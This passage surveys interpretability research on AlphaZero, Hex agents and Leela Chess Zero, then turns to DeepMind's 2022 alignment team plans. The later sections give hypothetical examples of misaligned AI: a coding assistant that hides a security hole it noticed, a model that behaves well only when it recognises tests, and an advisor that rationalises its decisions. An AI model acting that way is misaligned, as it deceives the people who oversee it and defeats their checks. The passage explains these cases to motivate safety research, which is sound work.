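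The researchers attribute this to how the two programs divide the work between search and evaluation. Stockfish searches deeper when pieces are being exchanged, so its evaluation function can ignore a capture that is about to happen. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, and then only the network's value estimate can account for the next capture. A probe on AlphaZero's activations would tend to count a queen that is about to be captured as already lost, while Stockfish's function still counts it as on the board.

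This was the first combination of concept, block and checkpoint that the researchers examined, so they did not pick it from many for being striking. A queen that can be taken is also unusual enough that twelve out of twelve is unlikely to be chance. But these are a handful of extreme errors from one probe, and McGrath and colleagues expect most prediction errors elsewhere to be simple failures of the probe. The proposed explanation also remains a hypothesis, because they did not test it by changing the activations that seem to represent the capture and measuring the effect on AlphaZero's value.

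### Does the network use what a probe can predict?

Every result in the study has the same limitation. McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation and provide no evidence of causation. A probe might also respond to something that merely accompanies the concept. Suppose a network had no representation of the bishop pair but tracked how many pieces had left the board. Both sides start with two bishops, so this number alone would predict the bishop pair better than chance.

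Testing on new positions does not remove the problem, because they come from the same archive, and an association that holds throughout human chess will hold there too. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) gives an example of how much can depend on familiar positions. Its chess network plays at grandmaster level, with a rating of 2750, but drops close to amateur level at Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares.

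Researchers usually deal with confounding by intervening, but McGrath and colleagues explain why this is difficult in chess. Suppose a queen is pinned, so that moving it would expose its own king to check. To isolate the effect of "the queen can be captured", a researcher would need a second position that differs only in that fact. But moving the queen to safety puts the king in check and changes many other concepts. A researcher could instead alter the activations that predict the concept. That would test whether the network uses this information, but it might produce a combination of activations that never occurs in real play, and the later blocks' response might be meaningless.

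Low scores are no easier to interpret than high ones, because the sparsity penalty can make a probe miss information that is present. McGrath and colleagues imagine a network with 64 activations, one for each square, that are positive when the opponent's queen stands on that square and can be captured. This network would represent the concept perfectly. Suppose that this happens on one square in only 0.1 per cent of positions, and that the activation there is then 1. Giving that activation a weight of 1 would reduce the average squared error by at most 0.001, but would add 0.003 to the loss even with the smallest penalty in the study, λ = 0.003. Training would therefore leave the weight at zero, and the probe would miss every capture on that square.

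Some concepts are also partly a matter of judgement. Stockfish's threat score depends both on which threats exist and on how serious its programmers thought each one was. If a probe predicts the score badly, the network may have missed the threats or weighted them differently. McGrath and colleagues think it more likely that the network weighted them differently, or that its representation was too spread out for a sparse probe, because the probes did well on specific threats such as mate in one. Another engine, or another version of Stockfish, would have given somewhat different scores.

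McGrath and colleagues accept that no particular value of r² marks the point at which a network represents a concept, but argue that comparisons matter more than single scores. If a concept can't be predicted from the input or the untrained network, but can be predicted after ten blocks of the trained one, then training must have made the information more accessible. This argument is sound. A sharp rise in the score is better evidence than a high score alone, and it supports the claim that AlphaZero's network computes something closely related to many human concepts. However, the study has only indirect evidence that AlphaZero's moves depend on those computations. The researchers also used the concepts to predict the network's value output, but that analysis is correlational too.

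The fixed list of concepts is another limit. Since most scores stop rising after about the tenth block, McGrath and colleagues infer that the later blocks either select moves or compute features that are not on their list. The probes therefore gave the least new information about the half of the network closest to the decision, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to check a system's decisions. Researchers have since tried to work without a fixed list. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* looks for concepts that human players do not yet have. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) starts from features in the components of a chess network, describes them by the squares where they are most active, and checks the descriptions with statistical tests based on the rules of the game.

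### Representing and using concepts in Hex

Meanwhile, a group at Brown University was studying an AlphaZero agent that plays the board game Hex. Their paper, *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022), combined probes with behavioural tests of whether the agent used the concepts it encoded.

In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect a different pair of opposite edges. Players know many small patterns that help with this, such as the bridge, in which two pieces of the same colour have two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one of these cells, the player connects the pieces by filling the other. Lovering and colleagues used nine concepts of this kind and 21 checkpoints of an agent that another researcher had trained on a 9 × 9 board.

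For each concept, they generated 2,500 boards and trained linear probes to detect whether the pattern was present. As a control, they rearranged the cells at random, in the same way for every board, and trained a second set of probes on the rearranged boards. These boards contain the same information, but their geometry means nothing in Hex. A concept's selectivity is the probes' accuracy on the normal boards minus the accuracy of the second set on the rearranged ones. Unlike the random targets in the chess study, this control keeps the real labels, so it shows how well a probe can detect a real concept when the network's knowledge of the board doesn't help.

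The behavioural tests used 100 boards for each concept. In a bridge test, the opponent fills one of the two empty cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all the helpful patterns to win. It was worse at avoiding dead cells, where a move cannot affect the result. The fully trained agent still played in them in 25 per cent of those tests. The probes also scored lower on dead cells than on other concepts. Lovering and colleagues suggest that the agent may have little reason to avoid a wasted move if it wins anyway.

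The agent's play began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. Lovering and colleagues infer that the search procedure finds a concept first, and that the network learns it later as it learns to match the search's choices. The chess study examined only AlphaZero's network, so its results may not extend to the complete system. Network and search together could already use a concept while a probe found little trace of it in the network's activations.

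Concepts that decide the game immediately were easiest to predict in the final layers, while those that help only in the long run were easiest to predict in the middle layers. Lovering and colleagues see a similar pattern in the AlphaZero plots, where being in check is clearest in deeper layers than material imbalance is. They call the comparison informal, and McGrath and colleagues had not sorted their concepts this way.

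The Hex study provides better evidence than probing alone that the agent uses the concepts it represents, but Lovering and colleagues did not show that the agent plays badly on the particular boards where its representation of a concept is wrong. They also acknowledge that an agent could pass all the tests for helpful patterns by following one general rule of interrupting any chain the opponent is about to complete.

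### Intervening on Leela Chess Zero

Few people could have run the missing experiment on AlphaZero itself. The journal version of the chess study says sharing the network's weights would be "technically infeasible at present". Later researchers used Leela Chess Zero, a strong engine modelled on AlphaZero whose networks anyone can download.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer transformer version of Leela. The network treats each of the 64 squares like a token in a language model, so every square has its own vector that each layer updates. The researchers switched off the search and used only the network's policy. They wanted to know whether the network looks ahead to future moves or relies entirely on rules of thumb about the current position, a question the mate-threat result had left open.

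The researchers collected 22,500 puzzles, each with a single winning move, that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. In one example, White moves a knight to g6 (the first move), Black captures it with a pawn (the second), and White's rook gives checkmate on h4 (the third). If Leela looks ahead, information about h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

To test this, Jenner and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the network on the puzzle and on a slightly altered copy, for example one with a piece added or removed. Then they took the activations for one square in one layer from the altered copy and inserted them into the run on the original puzzle. They measured how much this reduced the log-odds of the correct move, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives that move.

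In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands reduced the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, the researchers recorded the largest effect in each puzzle among 61 other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands. These effects averaged 0.55, enough to lower 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. Information on the square of a future move therefore had an unusually large effect on the present move.

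One attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry this information back to the square of the first move. Each attention head in Leela has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight between the third move's square and the first move's square to zero reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of the puzzles. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

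Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to predict the third move. It was right 92 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters. By itself, this result would have the same weakness as the AlphaZero probes. It is more convincing because the patching experiments had already shown that the network depends on the squares the probe uses.

Activation patching also partly addresses McGrath and colleagues' worry about meaningless combinations of activations, because the replacement activations come from a real run on a nearly identical position. The mixture of the two runs would still never occur naturally. The puzzles are a more serious limitation, because they are unusually hard positions that Leela solves, and many involve sacrifices. The effects were weaker when the opponent's reply did not land on the same square as the first move.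 The study does not describe the algorithm behind the look-ahead, and it cannot show whether the older AlphaZero network, which has a different design, worked the same way.

Safety is more visible in this work than in the AlphaZero study. Jenner and colleagues mention that learned optimization, in which a trained network searches for ways to achieve an objective, could pose new risks. They cite a 2019 paper on it that Vladimir Mikulik co-wrote, and suggest that researchers could study such risks on a small scale in networks like Leela.

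*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, which the 2024 study had not tested, but the behaviour varied greatly from one position to another.

Even information that affects the output may not decide it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed Leela's intermediate activations straight into its output stage to see which move the network would have chosen at each layer. In many puzzles, a middle layer favoured the correct move but the final output was a different one. Using Jenner and colleagues' selection criteria, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

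Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The network still represented the correct future moves, and interfering with those representations still made the right answer less probable, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The look-ahead was working, but later layers overrode it. The correct solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of these puzzles, while the network chose a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of them. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, the network's own value output gave a higher score to the position after the correct move than to the position after the move it chose.

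The later layers gave more weight to cautious concepts such as king safety and less to aggressive ones. When Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. This is causal evidence that the preference for safe moves contributes to the errors, although it may not fully explain the puzzles that remained unsolved. They conclude more broadly that a model may have capabilities that its outputs do not reveal. A probe that accurately predicts the right move from a middle layer can therefore be a poor guide to the move the network will make.

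## How AlphaZero's evaluation and play changed during training

In the chess study, McGrath and colleagues used probes to measure what information AlphaZero's layers contained. They also tracked the network's two outputs, its value and its policy, through training. They wanted to know which human concepts could explain its evaluation of a position, and whether it learned chess in the same order as people had.

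### Predicting the value from human concepts

To relate the value to human concepts, McGrath and colleagues fitted this formula:

v̂ = tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + b)

Here c₁ to cₙ are the values of n concepts in a position, w₁ to wₙ are adjustable weights, b is a constant and v̂ is the prediction of AlphaZero's value v. The function tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1, and AlphaZero's value output also ends with it. For each checkpoint, the researchers chose the weights that gave the smallest average gap |v̂ − v| over 100,000 positions. The formula uses only the concepts and the final output, not the network's activations.

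In the simplest version, the concepts were the differences in how many pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the two players had. Suppose the fitted weights were 0.2 for a pawn and 1.8 for a queen, with b = 0. An extra pawn would then give a predicted value of tanh(0.2) ≈ 0.20, and an extra queen tanh(1.8) ≈ 0.95. Dividing each weight by the pawn's weight gives the piece's worth in pawns, so this queen is worth 9. Chess books for beginners also value a queen at 9, a rook at 5, and a knight or bishop at 3. By 128,000 training steps, AlphaZero's piece values had come close to these conventional ones, although it had been rewarded only for the results of games.

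A second version used six of Stockfish's broader terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. The researchers divided each term by its standard deviation so that its weight reflects the effect of a typical difference in that term, regardless of Stockfish's units. In the 2021 results, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at about 32,000.

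For the journal version, McGrath and colleagues used three training runs and detected smaller effects earlier. The weights for material and space were distinguishable from zero at 2,000 steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility were distinguishable only after 8,000 steps and stayed small until about 32,000. The order is much the same in both versions. The probes' scores for many concepts also began to rise at 32,000 steps. This agreement in timing is useful because the two methods are applied to different parts of the network.

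The imbalance term had a small weight at 32,000 steps, but the weight soon fell back to about zero. Probes could predict this term from the early blocks but not from the last one. McGrath and colleagues consider this consistent with imbalance playing no direct part in AlphaZero's evaluation. However, the terms overlap. A player with an extra rook usually has more possible moves too, so the formula can put the weight on material or on mobility and predict almost equally well. A weight near zero may therefore mean only that the other five terms already cover what imbalance would add.

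### From twenty first moves to a few

White has 20 possible first moves, because each of the eight pawns can advance one or two squares and each of the two knights can jump to two squares. McGrath and colleagues measured how widely AlphaZero's policy spread its probability over these moves with the entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. The untrained network gives every move a probability of about 1/20, so

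H = −20 × (1/20) × log₂(1/20) = log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits.

A player who always opened with the same move would have an entropy of 0. After a million training steps, AlphaZero's entropy was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits across training runs. The average in the journal version was 2.86 bits, equivalent to choosing evenly among about seven moves (2^2.86 ≈ 7.3).

Human players broadened their choice of first move over the centuries, whereas AlphaZero began with every option and discarded most of them. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, the entropy of the first move was 0.33 bits, about what it would be if players advanced the king's pawn two squares (1. e4) in 94 per cent of games and made one other move in the rest. By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits in top-level play, as moves such as 1. d4, which advances the queen's pawn, became popular.

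McGrath and colleagues don't claim to know why the human and AlphaZero records differ. One possibility is a real difference between people and neural networks. Another is that the human records come mostly from fairly expert players and combine many people's ideas, while AlphaZero's record includes its time as a beginner and follows a single strategy as it develops. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the contrast, since human beginners might also open with almost any move, but their games are rarely archived. AlphaZero's self-play games were also quick and included added randomness to encourage exploration. The researchers therefore caution against reading too much into its late preference for 1. d4. These conditions may also have kept the final entropy higher.

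For the first 25,000 training steps, AlphaZero's policy stayed roughly uniform. It then shifted towards 1. e4 and 1. d4 within about 30,000 steps, and most of the change for 1. e4 took 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the training. Black's replies to 1. e4 changed just as fast. Four popular replies, which advance the c-pawn or the e-pawn by one or two squares, began with a combined 20 per cent of the probability, as expected from a uniform policy over Black's 20 possible moves. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, their share rose to 80 per cent.

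AlphaZero learned its basic openings just after material had become important in its evaluation and while mobility was becoming important. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network needed these concepts before it could recognize a good opening. They compare the sudden change with similar jumps that other researchers had reported in large language models. Their suggestion is plausible, but the only evidence for it is that the changes happened at about the same time. Nobody trained a network without one of the concepts to see whether its openings suffered.

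### Four training runs, two different answers

A single training run can be a poor guide to what AlphaZero learns. The researchers trained the system four times from different random seeds, the numbers that fix the starting parameters and other chance events in training. They then compared the policies in the Ruy Lopez, one of the most studied openings. Both players advance their king's pawn two squares and bring out a knight, and White's bishop then attacks Black's knight. Most experts consider two replies about equally good: bringing out the other knight (3…Nf6, the Berlin Defence) and challenging the bishop with a pawn (3…a6). The fully trained networks gave these probabilities:

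| Training run | Knight move (3…Nf6) | Pawn move (3…a6) | Bishop move (3…Bc5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% |

Two runs strongly preferred one reply and two strongly preferred the other. McGrath and colleagues see this split as further support for the human view that neither reply is clearly better. The strength of each preference is more surprising, since a network that rated the moves equally might have split its probability between them. This may be because the policy both guides the search and is trained on its results, so a small early preference could reinforce itself.

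An analyst who saw only run 2 might have concluded that AlphaZero had found the Berlin Defence to be much the better move. The probes' results were far more stable, with very similar plots from two different seeds. In this study, then, chance had less effect on the general concepts a network acquired than on its choice between two good moves. This makes it harder to predict a system's behaviour from its concepts, because networks with much the same concepts can still play differently.

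### Kramnik's assessment

Vladimir Kramnik, who co-wrote the study and had been the first to champion the Berlin Defence at the top level, used games between checkpoints from a single training run to assess how AlphaZero's style changed. Each checkpoint was meant to play 100 games against the next. Kramnik gave his assessment before he saw the study's other results.

The version at 32,000 training steps won all 100 games against the one at 16,000. Kramnik thought the earlier version valued pieces only crudely, so it made bad exchanges and lost on material. The version at 64,000 steps then beat the one at 32,000 by 79 wins to 1, with 20 draws. He thought the main difference between these two was king safety. The weaker version underestimated its opponent's attacks and long-term sacrifices, and overestimated its own attacks.

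Between 64,000 and 128,000 training steps, the main change was again in king safety. The later version could tell which attacks would succeed, so it sometimes accepted sacrificed material, defended well and won with the extra pieces. Kramnik saw less difference in endgames or in positional play (slow improvements such as moving pieces to better squares). McGrath and colleagues report only 80 games between the two versions, of which the later one won 52, drew 20 and lost 8.

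Kramnik's account matches the order in the value analysis, with material first and king safety later, and the numbers cannot have influenced him. But it is one expert's interpretation, and the order may partly reflect what was visible in the games, since a version of AlphaZero that keeps losing pieces has few chances to show whether it can judge an attack.

Kramnik's comments on tactics, meaning short forcing sequences such as attacks and captures, suggested a further test. If later training had mainly improved AlphaZero's tactics, the stronger version's advantage should be larger in games from tactical openings than in games from positional ones. The 2021 version of the study compared the two kinds of opening using Elo ratings. A 100-point Elo advantage means an expected score of about 64 per cent, counting a draw as half a point. The Elo differences that McGrath and colleagues found were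 small, so the test adds little support to Kramnik's distinction. The main text of the journal version leaves the test out.

### Looking for patterns without human labels

All these comparisons started from what people already knew about chess, but McGrath and colleagues also tried two simple methods that don't need a list of concepts.

The first was non-negative matrix factorization. It relies on the fact that AlphaZero's activations, 256 per square after each block, are never negative. The activations for many positions can go into one large table Z, with a row for each square of each position and a column for each of the 256 activations. The method looks for two smaller tables, Ω and F, with no negative entries and a product as close as possible to the original:

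Z ≈ ΩF

Each row of F is a factor, a recurring pattern of activations. Ω gives the strength of each factor on each square. Suppose a network had three activations per square, and three squares had the activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (2, 2, 3). Two factors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), would reproduce all of them. The first square has the first factor at strength 2, the second has the second factor at strength 3, and the third has both at those strengths. Factors can only add to each other, which often makes them easier to interpret as separate parts.

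A researcher can then colour a chessboard according to one factor's strength on each square and try to recognize the pattern. Several of AlphaZero's factors made sense to a chess player, including the one for short diagonal moves that supported the evidence from the probes that information spreads across the board. The method uses human knowledge only to interpret the patterns, so it can reveal ones that nobody thought to look for. However, McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the factors in the later blocks. They published all the factors in an online visualization and wrote that developing better ways to explain them was an important task for future work.

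The second method measured the covariance between inputs and activations. For an input x, such as "a white knight is on f3", and an activation z, the covariance is the average of (x − x̄)(z − z̄), where x̄ and z̄ are the averages over all positions. If the knight is on f3 in half the positions, and the activation averages 0.8 in those positions and 0.2 in the others, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15. Repeating this for every piece and square produces a set of board maps that show which arrangements of pieces tend to accompany the activation.

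These maps have the same weakness as probes. A king that has castled kingside usually has a rook beside it, so an activation that responds only to the king will also covary with the rook. Covariance is also computed for one input at a time, so it can miss a unit that responds to a combination, such as a bishop and a queen on the same diagonal. The journal version's main text omits both this analysis and the test of openings.

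### New concepts for grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, again including McGrath and Hassabis, went on to look for concepts that people did not already have. They wanted to find the concepts behind AlphaZero's plans, so they studied the network together with its search, which the 2021 study had left out.

Their method compares lines of moves that the search considered. In a given position, AlphaZero prefers one line and rejects others as worse. Schut and colleagues assumed that some concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. To find a direction v, they solved this problem:

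minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + … so that v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t

Here zₜ⁺ is the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and zₜ⁻ is those after t moves of a worse line. The concept must be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one after each move. For something AlphaZero avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The minimization favours vectors with few non-zero entries. A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so a working version needs some margin. The search for new concepts focused on the last layer before the network divides into policy and value, and on a layer of the policy output. The 2021 probes had revealed least about this end of the network.

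Schut and colleagues first tested the method on known concepts. They used puzzles grouped by strategic theme, with 100 positions for each theme, and pushed the network's activations in the direction of the relevant concept. This made AlphaZero's policy choose a correct move more often, and the directions that had best separated positions with and without the concept had the largest effect. The experiment provides some of the causal evidence that the probing study lacked, because changing AlphaZero's activations changed its moves.

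To find new concepts, the researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. Choosing well in such a position probably depends on something the network learned late in training. The procedure produced many candidate directions, but a lot of them were useful only in the position they came from, so the researchers applied two filters.

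The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept from AlphaZero. The student was an earlier checkpoint that chose the same move as AlphaZero in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it to match AlphaZero's policy on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. They compared its progress with that of a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because training on any of AlphaZero's positions might help a little. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

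The second filter was novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. In the last layer before the outputs divide, the AlphaZero positions spanned 8,269 independent directions and the human positions 7,857, although the two sets of inputs spanned about the same number. The researchers kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts that had passed the first filter, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

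The novelty filter is weaker evidence than it may seem. Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison measures differences between the positions people and AlphaZero reach. A grandmaster might understand an idea even if it rarely occurs in a sample of human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to learn the concepts: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores as percentages without matching them to names. The number of puzzles each player saw implies the counts in this table:

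| Grandmaster | Before studying AlphaZero's lines | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the grandmasters improved from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of its puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to the square where AlphaZero would also place it, but AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, so that Black would drive the bishop away with a pawn. The pawn's advance weakened the area around Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work later. The grandmaster, who called AlphaZero's move "clever", solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of the four new ones afterwards. Another concept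 was playing for space while behind in material. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of its puzzles before the lesson, but missed the move in a new one afterwards.

All four players improved, but one of them by only a single puzzle. The final puzzles were different from the first ones, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their difficulty and quality may have varied. No group of players studied unrelated AlphaZero games for comparison, as one of the student networks had in effect done. Some of the gain might therefore come from easier puzzles or a better sense of how AlphaZero generally plays, rather than from the particular concepts. Another limitation is that the scoring measured agreement with AlphaZero. Several grandmasters mentioned its move in their comments but chose another, and those answers counted as wrong.

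The study appeared in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. In the abstract, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study "preliminary" and the result a "proof of concept", which is fair. The experiment with student networks is better evidence that the concepts can be taught, because it had a comparison group. It is still uncertain whether people lacked these concepts before the study.

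### The reasons for the chess study

McGrath and colleagues released their study of AlphaZero on 17 November 2021. In the abstract, they describe the question of what AlphaZero learns as one of "both scientific and practical interest". The practical interest is in explanation, since people may not understand even an accurate account of a network that shares none of their concepts. On 18 November, the chess publisher ChessBase, whose archive had supplied the human games, presented the study to chess players as a way to find out what chess can teach people about AI and what AI can teach them about chess, with questions about the history of chess, how AlphaZero learns to evaluate positions and whether it computes anything human-like.

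The journal version followed a year later, on 14 November 2022. It opens with Alan Turing's conjecture that a chess machine could learn from its own experience, and ends with the question of whether researchers can go beyond finding human knowledge and learn something new. McGrath and colleagues make no argument about AI safety in the main text, although DeepMind's safety researchers had taken up interpretability by then.

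Some people concerned with safety saw a use for the study anyway. A reader who shared the paper by McGrath and colleagues on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research, called it a significant improvement in interpretability for reinforcement learning agents. The reader had become "moderately more optimistic about interpretability in general", but worried that the approach would be hard to extend to fuzzier domains, where nobody can reliably program the concepts by hand.

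## Interpretability in the Alignment team's portfolio, 2022

Six months after the AlphaZero study came out, interpretability was on the project list of DeepMind's Alignment team. Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving published the list on 13 May 2022 in *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams*, a job advertisement on the forum LessWrong. McGrath and colleagues had justified the AlphaZero study mainly by its scientific interest, but a new project in the Alignment team needed an explanation of how it would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

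### Two safety teams

The Alignment team and the Scalable Alignment team both belonged to DeepMind's Technical AGI Safety group. Roughly, the Alignment team developed approaches to alignment, and Scalable Alignment tried to make the most promising ones work on the strongest models available. The Alignment team therefore ran many small projects at once, while Scalable Alignment concentrated on a few. Later in 2022, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher on the Alignment team, counted about 20 to 25 full-time staff across the two teams.

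The Alignment team relied on conceptual arguments rather than full-scale tests to judge whether a technique might still work on a far more capable system. Shah and Irving acknowledged that this was faster but gave the team less useful feedback from reality. This weaker feedback is a problem for interpretability because a method that explains a two-layer network may fail on an eighty-layer one for reasons nobody anticipated.

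The Alignment team wanted to prevent failures of "intent alignment", which Shah and Irving define as situations in which an AI system knowingly acts against its designers' wishes. Whether a system acts knowingly depends partly on what happens inside it. Suppose a coding assistant delivers a program with a security hole. It may have missed the hole, which would be an ordinary mistake, or detected it and delivered the program anyway, which would be a failure of intent alignment. The program is the same in both cases, and an assistant that had detected the hole might hide it even when asked to review its own work. Interpretability could in principle distinguish the two cases by showing whether the network had represented the hole.

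Shah and Irving gave three examples of published work that team members had led: learning objectives from people's feedback on hypothetical behaviour, using causal diagrams to understand agents' incentives, and studying the idea of agency in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. None of these is an interpretability study. Over the previous year, however, the team had moved away from some of its earlier topics. Its current empirical projects were:

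- demonstrating inner alignment failures, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded
- explaining grokking, in which a network that has memorized its training examples suddenly starts to do well on new ones after much more training
- developing interpretability tools for large language models, "along similar lines as Anthropic's work"
- testing process-based feedback, which rewards a system for how it reaches an answer and not only for the answer, on an existing benchmark

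The team also had conceptual projects, including one on what could go wrong if AI systems became so sophisticated that people could no longer judge the reasoning behind the systems' decisions, only the outcomes.

### A theory of change for every project

Researchers on the Alignment team had more freedom than most of their colleagues at DeepMind. To start a project, they had to find enough collaborators and convince their manager that it would reduce existential risk about as well as anything else they could do. Every new project also needed a theory of change, an explanation of how it would reduce that risk. Shah and Irving wanted this rule to keep the team from working on interesting conceptual problems that turned out to be unrelated to the situations that worried them.

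A theory of change for a tool that reads a language model's internal states might go like this. A lab trains a model that learns to pursue a goal nobody intended. The model recognizes tests and behaves well in them, so the lab's ordinary checks miss the problem. Before release, the tool finds the computation that makes the model behave differently in tests. The people in charge believe the result and retrain the model or hold it back.

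Each part of this account needs its own evidence. Correlational evidence like that from the AlphaZero probes would not be enough to show that the tool can find the computation. The last part concerns people's decisions rather than neural networks. Krakovna told a reader in 2022 that DeepMind's safety researchers could only make recommendations and had no power to shut down projects. A theory of change for interpretability therefore had to explain why a result would persuade somebody else.

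The researcher would then have to compare the tool with other projects. For example, demonstrations of inner alignment failures might convince other laboratories of the danger years before anyone could reliably read a large model's internal states.

It is hard to know how much difference the rule made. A researcher who already wants to study the internals of transformers can usually think of a way the work might reduce risk, and the manager they must convince works in the same field. The rule is good evidence that the team justified interpretability by existential risk, but much weaker evidence of why any particular person chose to work on it. Still, colleagues can criticize a justification once it is written down, and the team encouraged members with very different views to debate each other, including as a project in its own right.

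### What Anthropic had published

Former OpenAI employees founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. By the time of the advertisement, it had published two long studies of transformers. One, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (December 2021), analysed each attention head through the matrices W_QK and W_OV. The researchers used this method to reverse-engineer transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers.

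The two-layer models contained induction heads, which continue a sequence that has occurred earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Garry Kasparov" and later "Garry" again, and that each word is one token. A head in the first layer records at every position which token came just before it. At the second "Garry", the induction head attends to the position where the previous token was "Garry". The token there is "Kasparov", so the head raises the probability that "Kasparov" comes next. The two heads form a circuit, since neither could do this alone.

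In March 2022, Anthropic researchers argued that induction heads might account for much of in-context learning, a language model's ability to predict a text better as it processes more of it. These heads formed during a short period early in training, when in-context learning also improved sharply. The researchers had causal evidence for small models, but their evidence for larger ones was mostly correlational.

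This research uses reverse engineering, while the AlphaZero study relied mainly on concept-based probes. It is also about language models, which Scalable Alignment was already trying to make safe.

The grokking project was closely connected to interpretability. Neel Nanda, who had worked on transformer circuits at Anthropic, discussed his own grokking research on AXRP (2023), a podcast about AI safety research. He said he had tried very hard to understand the network at the end of training, and that what had happened during training then "just fell out". Grokking is also fairly directly relevant to safety, because a laboratory that tests a model one week could miss a dangerous ability that appears suddenly the next.

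### Matching explanations to reasoning

Scalable Alignment had a different use for interpretability. Its plan started from the usual way of building an AI assistant, which is to train a large model to predict text and then fine-tune it on human judgements of its answers. Shah and Irving thought that the judges might miss subtle errors, that the agent's reasoning might stay hidden from them, and that an agent that reasoned well in one situation might fail in another. The team planned to give the judges help from experts and AI critics, to match the agent's explanations to its true reasoning, and to red-team the models by deliberately searching for situations in which they fail.

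Interpretability was one way to do the matching. Suppose a bank's AI assistant advises against a loan and explains that the applicant's income is too low. The income is low, so a judge who checks the explanation finds nothing wrong with it. But the network may have relied on the applicant's postcode and produced the explanation afterwards, because judges tend to accept explanations about income. Shah and Irving call this rationalization. An experiment like the later activation patching in Leela Chess Zero could test for it. The researcher would run the network on an application that differs only in having a higher income, copy the activations that represent income into the original run, and see whether the advice changes.

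A complete record of the agent's reasoning might fill terabytes even after compression, too much for any judge to read, so judges with access to it would still need help finding the part that matters. One proposal was debate, in which two AI agents argue for different answers and a person decides between them. The judge sees only one of the enormous number of debates the agents could have about a question, so training has to produce agents whose actual debate reflects what all the others would have revealed. Even then, the judge would miss rare failures unless somebody looked for them.

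Shah and Irving wanted a form of supervision that could use strong interpretability tools if anyone developed them, but they did not assume that interpretability would succeed. The alternative was to make the agent's reasoning explicit, for example by having it write out its steps as it works. Scalable Alignment could therefore go ahead with debate and red-teaming while the Alignment team tried to build the tools.

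### Components and enablers

On 2 June 2022, Krakovna published "Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers", an overview that placed interpretability within a wider scheme. She based it on talks to student groups and presented it as her own view of the field, but she also included it in *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (2022), a collection of the team's posts that she published under her forum name, Vika.

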